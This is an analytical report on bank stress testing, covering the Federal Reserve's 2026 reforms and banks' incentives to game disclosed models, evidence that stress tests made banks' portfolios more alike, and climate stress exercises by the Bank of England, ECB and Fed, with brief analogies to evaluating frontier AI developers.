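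One commenter also called the scenario too severe and implausible, as Barr had predicted somebody would. The commenter asked for a smaller rise in the extra interest that companies with a BBB credit rating pay compared with the government. This gap grew by 4.4 percentage points to 5.7 in the draft, and the commenter wanted it to grow by 3.5 points to 4.8. Kelleher, who wanted tougher scenarios, proposed no alternative figures.

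The Fed kept the peak of 5.7 points. It increased the fall in share prices from 54 percent in the draft to 58 percent in the final version as it brought in newer data. Banks' objections therefore did not noticeably soften the main recession scenario. This is weak evidence, though, because Barr's concern was about what happens after many rounds of comments.

Kelleher made the different criticism that banks could easily have predicted the scenario, which was another severe global recession with falling asset prices. He argues that a good test should look for dangers that people have missed, and that banks will object to any scenario that departs from past recessions. In its own review, the Fed partly concedes that setting the overall severity in a consistent way makes the scenarios more predictable and gives less weight to the particular dangers of the moment. The Fed considers this predictability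 an advantage because it keeps the test stable from year to year, but it also helps banks that want to game the test.

In the results published in June 2026, the banks' total capital fell by less than in any test since the 2020 reform (Campbell, 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*). The Federal Reserve (2026) had left its models largely unchanged from the year before. The banks may have become safer, or better at preparing for the test. The scenario may also have been milder, since Barr had said in October that the draft was at the low end of stressfulness compared with earlier years. The overall figure is not enough to tell these explanations apart. The results did not change any bank's buffer, because the Fed had voted in February to keep the existing buffers until 2027, when it could use models that took public comments into account.

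### The final rules

On 30 September 2026 the Fed adopted the changes by six votes to one, with Barr again voting against. The Fed will seek public input on its scenarios and models every year and average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍) reports that the duty to seek comment on models applies to material changes, and that the final rules are largely the same as the 2025 proposals. The averaging starts in 2028 so that it uses only results from models that reflect public comments.

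The Fed expects the changes to reduce the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing the overall level. Averaging has roughly this effect because a bank's requirement then changes each year by half the difference between this year's result and the one from two years ago, rather than by the full difference between this year's result and last year's. If results move randomly around a stable level, those two differences are typically the same size, so averaging halves the typical change.

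Averaging also delays the response to a real increase in risk. If a bank makes much riskier loans and its result jumps from 3 to 5 percent and stays there, its requirement is only 4 percent in the first year and reaches 5 percent in the second. Averaging also does little to discourage gaming, because a bank that makes one year's result look better than it should gets half the benefit that year and half the next.

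Two other changes could make gaming harder. Banks with large trading operations will face two different market shocks each year, and the Fed will count whichever causes the larger loss, so a hedge that pays out in only one of them will be worth less. The Fed has also proposed testing banks' finances as of 30 September instead of 31 December. It published the draft 2026 scenarios in October 2025, which gave banks about two months to make adjustments before the December date. If banks see the draft only after the September date, they can't rearrange their balance sheets in response to it, although they can still prepare using the published guides.

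The Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association welcomed the final rules and said public participation would make the test more accurate. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at Better Markets, said the test was increasingly hollow and the Fed should stop using it to set capital requirements. He would rather the Fed used it flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

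### Separating the test from capital requirements

Barr had proposed something similar in September 2025. Under his plan, the Fed would keep testing banks and publishing each bank's results, but it would set the stress capital buffer through ordinary regulation instead of basing it on those results. He thinks the current minimum of 2.5 percent is probably right for most banks outside the group that regulators consider most important to the global financial system. The largest trading banks would need more, perhaps through a requirement tied to their trading risks.

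This would remove the legal reason for publishing the models and scenarios for comment. The Fed could then change them whenever it wanted and run several scenarios, as it began to do when Barr led supervision. Those extra scenarios, which did not affect capital requirements, included a recession with high inflation and the failure of large nonbank financial firms.

Barr admits that a general formula would fit individual banks less well than a test of each bank's own loans and investments. He would let the Fed impose special requirements on particular banks in exceptional cases, and revise the formula if the tests repeatedly showed that it set requirements too high or too low. Banks would know the new formula too, and could look for assets that it treats too leniently, so his plan would protect the test from gaming better than it would protect the capital requirement. Banks would still care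 about their published test results because investors would read them, but would have less to gain from improving them.

### When a regulator should reveal its model

The strongest argument against secrecy is that it can discourage banks from making good loans. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) analyses this problem mathematically. Banks game the regulator's model if they know it, but if it is kept secret, they may avoid investments that would benefit society for fear of failing the test.

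Suppose a new kind of loan would earn a bank $10 million if the bank passes the stress test, but would cost it $30 million if the loan makes it fail. If the bank does not know how harshly the regulator's model treats such loans, it will lend only if it thinks the chance of failing is below 25 percent, the point at which the expected gain (0.75 × $10 million) equals the expected loss (0.25 × $30 million). A bank that puts the chance at 40 percent will not lend, even if the loan is sound. If it could see the model, it would lend whenever the model was lenient, including when the leniency was a mistake.

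A regulator can reduce this excessive caution by keeping the test secret but making it easier to pass. Leitner and Williams show that some disclosure may still be the best policy, for example if banks having too little capital would do little harm. That condition seems unlikely to hold for the largest banks, whose failure can damage the whole economy. But the result undermines the view that a regulator should always keep its model secret, and it supports the Fed's argument that more transparency could increase lending. Whether the Fed has struck the right balance depends on how much secrecy was reducing worthwhile lending and how much disclosure will lead banks to game the test.

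### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

An earlier American test shows another way a published model can fail. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are companies Congress created to support the mortgage market. They buy home loans from lenders and guarantee investors against losses if borrowers default. A 1992 law required their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, to set part of their capital requirement with a stress test. The law described the test's main conditions and required the regulator to write rules detailed enough for an outsider to run the calculation and get the same answer.

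Both companies kept passing the test until the government had to take control of them in September 2008. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) examined how the test estimated losses on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages and found two problems. The regulator never updated the model or its parameters while the rule was in force, and the scenario's fall in house prices was too mild. Each problem made the test substantially underestimate losses and the capital the companies would need.

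Barr cites this case as a warning about what public comment could do to the Fed's test. The case is good evidence that a test can become dangerously out of date, but weaker evidence about gaming, because the two problems that Frame, Gerardi and Willen found would have made the test understate losses even if neither company had tried to exploit them.

A stale model and gaming can both make a bank look safer than it is, but they need different remedies. Suppose a model assumes that mortgages lose 2 percent of their value in a recession, and a bank holds $100 billion of them. Lending standards then loosen across the country, and the true figure rises to 5 percent. The test still shows a loss of $2 billion when the real loss would be $5 billion. The regulator needs to update the model, and keeping it secret would not have helped because the bank has not gamed anything.

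Now suppose lending standards stay the same, but the model treats two kinds of mortgage alike even though one would lose 2 percent in a recession and the other 5 percent. A bank that knows this can sell $50 billion of the safer kind and buy the same amount of the riskier kind, which pays more interest. This would add $1.5 billion to its real loss in a recession without changing its projected loss. Secrecy would make this harder, because the bank would not know that the model ignored the difference. Updating the model would also help, but if the regulator publishes the new version, banks can look for mistakes in that one too.

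The two problems can also make each other worse. As a model gets older, it usually contains more mistakes for banks to exploit. Banks that profit from those mistakes have a reason to object to the regulator's corrections, and a formal comment process gives them an opportunity.

Under its new rules, the Fed can still change its scenario every year, and it can change its models after seeking comment on any material changes. Its test therefore differs from the one that failed in 2008, which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept passing. But in its October 2025 proposal, the Fed asked whether it should also write its models into its regulations, which would make the two tests much more alike.

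## US bank stress tests: whether they made banks more alike

Fed officials had worried long before Barr that disclosure would lead banks to copy the Fed's models and crowd into the same assets. As Fed chairman, Bernanke (2013) warned in *Stress Testing Banks* of a "model monoculture" in which every bank would miss the same danger.

The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Disclosure of the Models Used* (2017) warned that if the largest banks all held the assets its models favoured, a shock to those assets would hurt them all at once. The proposal asked the public how to limit this risk. The final version, *Enhanced Disclosure of the Models Used* (2019), repeated the warning. The Fed decided to publish its most important equations and some estimated loss rates, but not the full models.

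Banks can therefore become more alike in the assets they hold, the models they use or the risks they neglect, and these don't have to occur together. For example, two banks could make identical loans but judge the risks with different models.

### Changes in what banks lend

The best evidence on assets comes from a Boston Fed paper, *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Bank Lending* (2020). Bräuning and Fillat used confidential data on nearly all the large business loans of 19 tested banks from late 2011 to the end of 2016. They calculated the share of each bank's portfolio in each category and scored every pair of banks on how closely those shares matched.

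By this measure, the banks' overall portfolios became about 6 percent more similar. Their business loans became about 10 percent more similar in credit rating and region, and about 5 percent more similar in industry. Large banks outside the test hardly changed on this measure. The score has no natural unit, so it is hard to say whether 6 percent is a lot.

The banks that did badly in the test changed the most. Bräuning and Fillat found that, compared with other banks, the quarter with the largest projected falls in capital became 6 percent more similar to the better-performing half over the following year, 10 percent more similar to the best quarter and 15 percent more similar to the best tenth. One would expect this if they were trying to get a better result next time. But banks with poor results also tended to have unusual portfolios, and an unusual bank may move back towards the average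 whatever its test result.

Bräuning and Fillat found that banks with poor test results cut lending more than other banks did to the same company in the same quarter. If the company had simply wanted to borrow less, all its lenders should have lent it less. The banks with poor results cut back especially on the kinds of loan that added most to their projected losses. They did not make more of the loans that did well in the test, so this part of the convergence came from banks giving up the same loans. Companies that depended on these banks could not replace the credit. If a company borrowed only from banks with poor results, its investment growth fell by 14 percentage points more than that of a comparable company that borrowed from none of them.

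### Correlations between bank shares

A second study reports a much larger effect. *United They Fall* (Gandhi and Purnanandam, 2021) compared 50 banks legally required to undergo stress tests, each with more than $10 billion in assets, with 172 smaller banks that were exempt. It used share prices from 1995 to 2020 and removed the part of each share's movement that reflected the overall stock market. If two banks have similar risks, what remains should tend to rise and fall together.

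The average correlation between pairs of banks was no higher than 0.10 before 2009, and between 0.10 and 0.15 from 2009 to 2013. The first test under the formal rules of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US banking reform after the crisis, took place in 2013. By the end of 2019, the average correlation had reached about 0.40. Insurers, brokers and other financial companies showed no such rise, and neither did any of 12 other industries.

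Gandhi and Purnanandam also followed eight banks that failed a test or passed only conditionally. Afterwards, these banks' correlation with the other tested banks rose by about a further 0.04. This supports the idea that banks change in order to pass, although the sample is small. A bank could also fail because of poor capital planning, which would give it less reason to change its loans.

Correlation also rose among untested banks after 2013, by about two-thirds as much as among tested banks, which weakens the comparison between them. Gandhi and Purnanandam describe the pattern as absent in untested banks, but their simplest regression shows an increase of 0.19 there, against 0.29 among tested banks. Testing could therefore explain at most 0.10 of the increase, or about 0.07 when the regression accounts for banks' size and debt.

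The tested banks present a similar problem. Those with less than $50 billion in assets ran their own tests, and, unlike for the largest banks, the Fed did not use the results when deciding whether to approve their payments to shareholders. Their correlations rose too. Gandhi and Purnanandam take this as a sign that size does not explain the result, but it could also mean that something other than the test affected all these banks.

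The study also found that test results converged. Among the same 18 large banks, the standard deviation of the lowest projected capital ratio fell from over 2 percentage points in 2013 to just over 1 in 2018. This could have happened because the banks' risks became more similar, or because weak banks raised capital to catch up with strong ones, as the test intended. The study measured similarity more directly by comparing what banks own and how they earn their income. On both measures, similarity increased more among tested banks than among untested ones.

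### Whether banks copied the Fed's model

For several years, the Fed and the large banks each ran the same recession scenario through their own models and published the results, so economists could see whether the banks' projections were moving towards the Fed's. Hirtle, Kovner and McKay began this work in *Becoming More Alike?* (2014), a post on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics. They noted that the results differed mainly because the Fed and the banks used different models.

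A year later, Liberty Street Economics' *Are BHC and Federal Reserve Stress Test Results Converging?* (2015) compared three years of Fed and bank projections, totaled across the 18 largest banks. In 2015, the Fed projected a combined loss of about $200 billion and the banks projected about $160 billion. This gap had narrowed since 2013, but the gap in projected loan losses was about the same. Between 2014 and 2015, the Fed's and the banks' projections moved closer on most kinds of consumer loan and further apart on loans to businesses.

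Even a narrowing gap would not prove that banks were copying, because a milder scenario can also narrow it. Suppose one model adds 1 percentage point to the loss rate on consumer loans for each point that unemployment rises, and another adds 2. If unemployment rises by 4 points in the scenario, their projected loss rates differ by 4 points. If it rises by only 3 points in next year's scenario, the same models differ by 3.

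Looking at banks one by one avoids some of this difficulty. Liberty Street Economics' *Are BHCs Mimicking the Fed's Stress Test Results?* (2015) tested whether a bank's projections followed its own from the year before or the Fed's, and found that they followed its own. When the Fed projected higher loan losses than a bank did, the bank lowered its loss projection the next year almost half the time. Banks' revenue projections did move towards the Fed's, but the previous year's gap between them explained little of the change.

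There was little sign by 2015 that banks were copying the Fed's models, but the Fed then described those models only in general terms, which made them hard to copy. The results are therefore a poor guide to what banks will do once the Fed publishes full documentation every year.

It will also be harder to find out whether the tests made banks more alike, because fewer banks now have to run their own. According to Risk.net's *DFAST monoculture is its own test*, every bank with more than $10 billion in assets once had to do so. Since the 2019 reforms, only the eight most important banks must run a test every year. Some other large banks run one every two years, and most banks with less than $250 billion in assets no longer have to.

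The Fed had good reason to want both its own model and the banks' models. According to the Federal Reserve's *Stress Testing Policy Statement* (2019), banks' models often give materially different losses for the same loans, so capital requirements based on them would not be comparable. But as Bernanke pointed out, the differences between banks' models can reveal something the Fed's model has missed. In 2011 Bill Dudley, then president of the New York Fed, compared a regulator that dictates every step of a test to a parent who shows a child how to solve each homework problem and never learns whether the child could do it alone.

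Banks that keep separate models can still buy the same assets. A bank can trust its own model and still prefer loans rated safe by the Fed's model, because the Fed's model determines its stress test result. Rhee and Dogra (2024) analyse this mathematically in *Stress tests and model monoculture*. In their theory, a regulator with imperfect information labels some healthy banks as risky. Banks try to avoid the label by choosing portfolios that the regulator considers safe, so the banking system becomes less diverse.

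In an earlier draft, *Optimal Stress Tests and Diversification* (2017), Dogra and Rhee showed why this is difficult to prevent. Once the regulator has run the test, publishing the results is always the better choice because it restores confidence. But banks expect this and choose their portfolios accordingly. The regulator would therefore do better if it could commit in advance to a different policy. The theory fits the American evidence fairly well, since banks' loans converged while their projections of loan losses mostly did not.

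### Risks outside the scenario

A stress test can also make banks care less about dangers it does not cover. Suppose two loans pay the same interest. One would lose 10 percent of its value in the recession described in the Fed's scenario. The other would lose only 2 percent in that recession but 15 percent in a long drought, which the scenario does not include. A bank managing its own risk would weigh both dangers. If its capital requirement depends only on the recession, it has a reason to prefer the second loan, and so does every other bank in the test.

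Gandhi and Purnanandam looked for evidence of this. They took 12 economic and financial series from the Fed's scenarios and extracted the main pattern in how they moved, which accounted for about 80 percent of the variation. They then built a portfolio of shares whose returns were unrelated to that pattern. After 2013, tested banks became more exposed to this portfolio than untested banks did.

This evidence is suggestive, but the portfolio is only a rough stand-in for untested risk. It may still reflect the other 20 percent of the variation in the 12 series. The series also leave out house prices and share prices, both of which fall in the Fed's recession. Because the portfolio is a statistical construction, it is hard to say what real danger the banks were taking on.

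The Fed had tried to prevent this kind of neglect. Bernanke acknowledged that a common scenario would leave out some risks, such as legal costs specific to one bank. The Fed therefore also required large banks to write their own scenarios and to estimate their losses under both sets.

### Other explanations for the convergence

Stress tests were one of many changes after 2008. Stricter international capital rules, known as Basel III, could also have pushed banks towards the same assets. Bräuning and Fillat ended their sample in 2016 partly to avoid the years when these rules took effect. In a later version, *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Banks' Portfolio Similarity* (2025), they found the same shift when they compared assets that count equally towards ordinary capital requirements, so those requirements can't be the whole explanation. The share-price study runs to 2020, so Basel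 III is more likely to have affected its results.

Banks also faced the same economic conditions. The Fed was buying huge amounts of bonds, and investors were putting more money into funds that trade many bank shares together. Gandhi and Purnanandam reply that the bond buying began in 2008, well before correlations rose sharply, and that both changes affected untested banks too. This is a fair reply about the extra increase at tested banks, but it doesn't rule out these conditions as a cause of the larger increase that both groups shared.

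There is a further difficulty with using correlations. Suppose the movement in a bank's shares has a part common to all banks, with variance C, and a part specific to that bank, with variance S. If every bank is alike in this respect, the correlation between any two is:

Correlation = C / (C + S)

With C at 1 and S at 9, the correlation is 0.10. If S falls to 1.5, the correlation rises to 0.40, roughly the increase that happened, even though the common risk has not changed. Each bank is also less risky, because its total variance has fallen from 10 to 2.5. Banks would produce this effect by spreading their loans more widely, and Bräuning and Fillat found that individual banks did become more diversified. Diversification probably does not explain the whole rise, but because of it, a fourfold increase in correlation does not necessarily mean that shared risk rose fourfold.

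The tests probably made large banks' loans somewhat more similar. The loan data are better evidence of this than the share prices, and they suggest a smaller effect.

### When similarity does harm

Whether it is bad for banks to be alike depends on how large the losses are. Two hypothetical banks each have $100 billion of loans and $15 billion of capital. One lends only to farms and the other only to shops. If farm loans lose 20 percent of their value, the first bank loses $20 billion and fails, while the second is unharmed. If each bank had split its loans equally between farms and shops, each would lose $10 billion and both would survive. But if farm loans lost 40 percent, each of these mixed banks would lose $20 billion and both would fail, leaving no healthy bank to keep lending or to buy the failed banks' assets.

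Now suppose the regulator's model is too lenient towards farm loans, so both banks put 60 percent of their money into them. Each bank is still more diversified than when it had only one kind of customer, but the system is less diversified, because farm loans have grown from $100 billion to $120 billion of the $200 billion total. Both banks now fail if farm loans lose more than 25 percent, whereas with an equal split they could have survived a loss of up to 30 percent. Bräuning and Fillat found the same combination of more diversified banks and a more concentrated system in real data.

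Similarity can also be a sign that the tests worked. If a test led some banks to stop lending to home buyers without checking their incomes, banks would become more alike and safer. This may partly explain the convergence in business loans. Banks with poor results cut the loans that added most to their projected losses, and loans with low credit ratings added more than loans with high ones. If the Fed's model was right about those loans, cutting them made the banks safer. If it was wrong, banks gave up good loans or kept bad ones whose losses the model underestimated.

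A similarity score is the same in either case, so telling them apart would require checking whether the loans that banks kept did worse in a real recession than the Fed had projected. In 2020, Bräuning and Fillat left open whether the more concentrated system was riskier or lent to safer borrowers. They were more worried in their 2025 version, where they reported that banks' contributions to the risk of the whole system had increased. Gandhi and Purnanandam make no claim about whether the tests did more harm than good, since a test that makes bank failures rarer could be worthwhile even if the remaining failures tend to happen together.

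## Climate stress tests of banks

Since 2021, central banks have asked commercial banks to estimate what climate change could cost them, sometimes over 30 years. The central banks supplied shared scenarios and left most of the modelling to the banks. The Fed can check its recession models against the defaults that followed past recessions, but no such records exist for 3°C of warming or a rapid worldwide move away from fossil fuels. Under a common scenario, frontier AI developers would likewise have to use their own methods to estimate harms that have rarely or never happened.

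The exercises cover two kinds of risk. Physical risk comes from the climate itself, such as damage from floods and droughts. Transition risk comes from the shift to a low-carbon economy. For example, a high carbon tax could bankrupt a coal company and leave its bank with an unpaid loan.

### How the NGFS builds its scenarios

Most of these exercises start from the scenarios of the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a voluntary group of central banks and supervisors founded in 2017. The NGFS had 150 member central banks by September 2026 (De Meulemeester, 2026, *NGFS widens nature risk research as central banks grapple with biodiversity threats*). Its scenarios are meant to give supervisors a "common starting point" (Bank of England, *Key elements of the 2021 Biennial Exploratory Scenario*).

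*Note on key assumptions of NGFS long-term scenarios Phase V* (Ju, Anz and colleagues, 2025) describes the fifth set of NGFS scenarios, which came out in November 2024. Its seven scenarios differ mainly in climate policy. In Current Policies, governments keep only the policies already in effect. In Net Zero 2050, they cut the world's net emissions to zero by 2050. In Delayed Transition, they add no new policies until 2030 and then have to act much more forcefully.

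All seven scenarios share one projection of population and economic growth, drawn from the family that climate scientists use for emissions scenarios. In this projection, the world has 9.5 billion people in 2050, and yearly output grows from $112 trillion in 2015 to $281 trillion. Holding these numbers fixed makes the effect of climate policy easier to see, but it also means that none of the scenarios starts from a world whose economy stagnates for other reasons.

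Research institutes then run a chain of models. Three models of the energy system, land use and the economy calculate how the world could meet each scenario's climate policy, along with the resulting emissions, energy prices and carbon price. The carbon price is the cost of cutting the last tonne of emissions needed to meet the target, so it represents all climate policies together and is not a prediction of any actual tax. A climate model converts the emissions into temperatures, and an equation called a damage function estimates the economic output lost to the warming. Finally, a macroeconomic model called NiGEM converts these results into variables familiar to banks, such as inflation and interest rates.

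Modellers make judgment calls at each stage. In two of the three energy models, investors know all future policies in advance, so they stop building coal plants long before a carbon price makes them unprofitable. In the third, investors have limited foresight. A supervisor who prescribes Net Zero 2050 must therefore still choose which model's version to use. In Delayed Transition, the NGFS also adds one percentage point to the extra return that investors demand in 2031 and 2032, to represent a loss of business confidence, and a different figure would change the recession in every user's results.

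### From a carbon price to a bad loan

The NGFS does not tell a bank which of its borrowers will default. The bank has to estimate that itself, along with how much it would lose on each default:

Expected loss = amount owed × probability of default × share lost if the borrower defaults

Suppose a cement company makes a yearly profit of $50 million and emits 1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the carbon price rises by $100 a tonne in the scenario, the company's costs rise by $100 million. One bank assumes that the company can pass 80 percent of this on to its customers, leaving the company with a profit of $30 million. Another bank assumes 30 percent, which turns the profit into a loss of $20 million. Both banks have followed the scenario, but only the second expects the company to have trouble repaying its loan.

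Banks also have to fill gaps in the scenario. The Federal Reserve's *Pilot Climate Scenario Analysis Exercise* (2024) describes how six large American banks did this. Their existing loan models required variables that the NGFS did not supply, such as commercial property prices and the extra interest that risky companies pay, as well as figures for individual industries and regions. The banks estimated these with their own models or bought them from outside firms, and their figures for the same industry differed.

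### The Bank of England: tenfold differences on the same customer

Seven banks and building societies took part in the Bank of England's exercise, along with the largest insurers. The banks accounted for about 70 percent of bank lending to British households and businesses. They estimated their losses over 30 years in three scenarios adapted from the NGFS, according to the Bank of England's *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022).

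In Early Action, the carbon price rises steadily from about $30 a tonne to just under $900 in 2050. In Late Action, it stays at $30 until 2030 and then climbs to more than $1,000, and Britain has a recession in which unemployment reaches 8.5 percent. In No Additional Action, governments adopt no new climate policies, and by 2050 the world is 3.3°C warmer than before industrialization. Scientists would expect that much warming only later in the century, but the Bank moved it forward to fit the 30-year scenario.

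The banks' projected losses were highest in the Late Action scenario, where climate change added about £110 billion. About 40 percent of the losses came in the first five years of the transition. Across all firms and scenarios, costs averaged 10 to 15 percent of yearly profits. The Bank concluded that firms could bear the costs of the transition, and it did not use the results to set capital requirements.

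About a fifth of the banks' most significant corporate lending went to companies that also borrowed from another bank in the exercise, so the Bank could compare estimates for the same company in the same scenario. On average, the most pessimistic estimate of the loss rate was around ten times the most optimistic one. Losses on these shared customers in Late Action would have been 2.3 times what the banks reported if every bank had used the highest estimate for each customer, and about a fifth of what they reported if every bank had used the lowest.

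Some of this disagreement was legitimate. Banks had made different types of loan to the same company, and a lender with good collateral loses less than one without. They also disagreed about whether companies would carry out their plans to cut emissions, which nobody can know yet. The Bank had let firms choose their own methods so that they would build their skills.

The banks' total loss rates on corporate lending differed much less, with the highest typically about twice the lowest. Perhaps a bank that was too harsh on one customer was often too lenient on another, so the errors partly cancelled out. Errors would cancel out less for a developer that assesses a model against only a few threat scenarios.

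The common scenarios were more useful for finding problems that no single firm's assessment could have shown. Because every firm had responded to the same events, the Bank could add up their planned responses. In all three scenarios, the firms planned to reduce their exposure to similar carbon-intensive industries, mostly because they were following existing climate plans. The Bank warned that if they all did this faster than renewable energy could grow, the whole economy might suffer. In the No Additional Action scenario, the insurers' responses implied that about 7 percent of the households they covered could end up without insurance.

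### The European Central Bank: a common method as well

The European Central Bank (ECB) prescribed more than the Bank of England did. In the ECB's *2022 climate risk stress test* (2022), 41 banks projected their losses using a common method as well as common scenarios. They had to report losses separately for 22 industries with high emissions and sort their mortgages by the energy efficiency of the homes.

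Three of the scenarios ran for 30 years and resembled the Bank of England's. The others were a sudden rise in the carbon price over three years, a severe drought and heatwave, and a flood. The banks' combined losses in these shorter scenarios came to around €70 billion. The results did not directly affect capital, but supervisors considered them in their yearly review of each bank.

The banks applied the common method to different data. They needed to know how much their borrowers emitted, but many companies did not publish this. About 70 percent of the emissions figures that banks reported were estimates, according to the ECB's *Main findings* (2022). Banks used different estimation methods and data suppliers, so they reported different emissions for the same company and started their projections from different figures.

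Banks also applied the prescribed numbers in ways that are hard to explain. In the flood scenario, homes lose 45 percent of their value in high-risk areas and 19 percent in medium-risk areas. A €140,000 mortgage on a €200,000 home would then equal 127 percent of the home's value in a high-risk area and 86 percent in a medium-risk area. The banks' projections should therefore have shown a clear gap between the two areas, but the ECB found that they did not always do so.

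The ECB considered about 10 percent of the banks to be relatively advanced at modelling climate risk. Another 10 percent or so used only ordinary economic variables in their loan models, with no climate factors. If a bank's model doesn't use a carbon price as an input, prescribing one in the scenario has little effect on the result.

In the 30-year scenarios, the ECB let banks assume that they would change their lending over time. Many projected that they would lend less to the industries with the highest emissions, which lowered their projected losses. In the scenario with no new climate policies, for instance, they lent half as much to energy suppliers as in the orderly transition. A single bank may well be able to get out of such loans in time, but if all banks try to, other lenders have to take over or the companies run out of credit. If capital requirements depended on the result, banks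 could easily use this assumption to look safer, though the ECB did not accuse them of doing so.

### The Federal Reserve: a hurricane for everyone and a disaster of their own

The Fed's 2023 pilot combined a common scenario with the banks' own scenarios, so it is especially relevant to how much a regulator should prescribe. The six participants were Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. The exercise had no consequences for their capital.

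For physical risk, every bank estimated how a severe hurricane in the northeastern United States would affect its property loans. The Fed specified the region, the climate conditions of 2050 and how rare the damage should be. In the harsher versions, the loss had a 1 in 200 chance of occurring in any year. The banks chose the storm's path, wind speed and rainfall.

This allowed banks to reach very different results. Some picked one storm from a computer-generated catalogue, while others averaged several storms that caused similar total damage. Suppose two banks, both following the instructions, have identical loans, all in one coastal city. The first picks a storm that hits the city and projects a loss of $80 million. The second averages four equally destructive storms, only one of which hits the city, and projects a loss of $20 million. The Fed acknowledged that such differences made it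 hard to compare the banks' estimates or add them up.

Each bank also chose a second disaster relevant to its own business. Most looked for the combination of hazard and region that would do the most damage to the properties securing their loans, and chose hurricanes, floods or wildfires in the Southeast or Southwest.

The disasters that the banks chose were much worse for them than the common hurricane. In the harshest version, where no property had insurance, the hurricane raised the average probability of default by about 0.4 percentage points for commercial property loans and 0.1 points for home loans. The banks' chosen disasters raised it by about 2.6 and 1.1 points. The gap is partly a result of the design, because the banks were looking for their weak spots. But if the Fed had prescribed only the northeastern hurricane, it would have missed most of the danger they found.

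For transition risk, the banks compared two NGFS scenarios, Current Policies and Net Zero 2050, over ten years. Most thought neither was stressful. The carbon price rose sharply in Net Zero 2050, but the wider economy stayed healthy, so the overall effect on their loans was limited.

The Fed concluded that stricter common assumptions would make results more comparable but could hide risks specific to one bank and discourage better methods. The hurricane results support the concern about hidden risks. There is less evidence that stricter assumptions would discourage better methods, since none of the three exercises prescribed the calculation.

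| | Bank of England, 2021–22 | ECB, 2022 | Federal Reserve, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Seven banks and building societies, plus insurers | 41 banks with loss projections | Six banks |
| Scenarios | Three over 30 years | Three over 30 years, one over three years, a drought and a flood | Two over ten years, a common hurricane and a disaster chosen by each bank |
| Main result | About £110 billion of extra bank losses in Late Action | About €70 billion of losses in the shorter scenarios | Default probability on commercial property loans up 0.4 points in the hurricane and 2.6 points in the banks' own disasters |
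| Effect on capital | None | No direct effect | None |

### Lessons and low estimates

All three authorities described their exercises mainly as a way to learn, and by that standard the exercises had some success. The Bank of England and the ECB both thought taking part had pushed firms to improve. About 40 percent of the banks in the ECB's exercise said they had a framework for climate stress tests. A year earlier, about 25 percent had carried out any climate stress test or similar analysis, although the questions in the two surveys differed somewhat.

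The exercises were much weaker as measurements of risk. The ECB wrote that its €70 billion figure "significantly understates the actual risk". The scenarios did not include a recession, the models were rudimentary, and supervisors had not corrected the banks' figures as they do in ordinary stress tests. The exercise also covered only about a third of the banks' total exposures. *ECB climate stress test unveils shortcomings in climate risk management*, published by the French bank Natixis, points out that neither the ECB's test nor the Bank of England's covered firms' whole balance sheets, so both may have understated losses.

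Bank of England staff estimated that fixing some of the gaps in the banks' models would raise corporate loss rates in the No Additional Action scenario by 40 percent. They also thought the increase in British insurance claims could be as much as four times what insurers had projected.

The insurers' results also point to a problem with letting firms do their own modelling. Many relied on software from outside suppliers that could not reproduce the scenario. Insurers that adjusted the software to match the scenario more closely typically projected much higher losses, so those that did less work looked safer. Lack of skill is a more likely explanation than gaming, because the results did not affect capital requirements. But a regulator that attached consequences to the results would reward firms for using the cruder method.

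Some simplifications probably made the loss estimates too high. The Bank of England assumed that firms would keep the same loans and investments for 30 years, and most banks in the ECB's drought scenario ignored insurance and government relief. The authorities still judged that the overall estimates were more likely to be too low than too high, at least for physical risk.

### One damage estimate, many users

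Banks disagreed about the inputs they chose themselves, but anyone who uses the NGFS scenarios also inherits the inputs the NGFS chose. One was an estimate by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, published in *Nature* in 2024, of how much warming would reduce economic output.

NGFS (2024) adopted a new damage function for its fifth set of scenarios because it reflected newer evidence and covered more of the damage. The previous function considered only average temperatures. The new one also included rainfall and temperature swings, and it allowed bad weather to hold back growth for longer. Projected losses rose to 15 percent of world output by 2050, with 2°C of warming, and 30 percent by 2100, with 3°C. These were three times the earlier estimates, according to Carbon Tracker's *New NGFS scenarios represent progress on climate risk implications for financial institutions*.

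Such estimates depend heavily on how long the damage lasts, which Ju and colleagues call an unresolved question. Suppose each of 30 hot years reduces output by 1 percent. If the economy fully recovers every time, output is 1 percent lower at the end. If it never recovers any of the loss, output is about 26 percent lower (0.99^30 ≈ 0.74).

In August 2025, *Nature* published two critiques of the paper (summarized in NGFS 2025). The economic data for Uzbekistan contained errors, and the results changed noticeably when the critics left out that country. The paper also probably understated its uncertainty, because neighbouring regions tend to have similar weather and economies, and it did not account for this. If 100 regions fall into ten groups of ten, and the regions within each group always move together, they provide only ten independent observations. Treating them as 100 makes the range of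 uncertainty about three times too narrow (the square root of 10 is 3.2).

The NGFS put a notice on its website and left the scenarios in use. It later updated the notice to tell users that the researchers had revised their analysis "with limited impacts on results", though the revision had not yet been peer reviewed. *Nature* retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* explains that the journal considered the problems too serious for a correction. The researchers said they would submit a new version.

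On the day of the retraction, the NGFS asked users to consider it when interpreting the scenarios, which it said were not forecasts. It also listed what the retraction did not affect, including results for transition risk alone and its separate short-term scenarios. An article from the American think tank AEI argued that the NGFS should have corrected its damage function immediately instead of asking people to note the retraction and keep using the scenarios.

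The criticism seems fair. Unlike the assumptions about future policy, the damage function was an estimate, based on historical data, of how the economy responds to the climate. If the data are wrong, the estimate is unreliable even if it is called a scenario.

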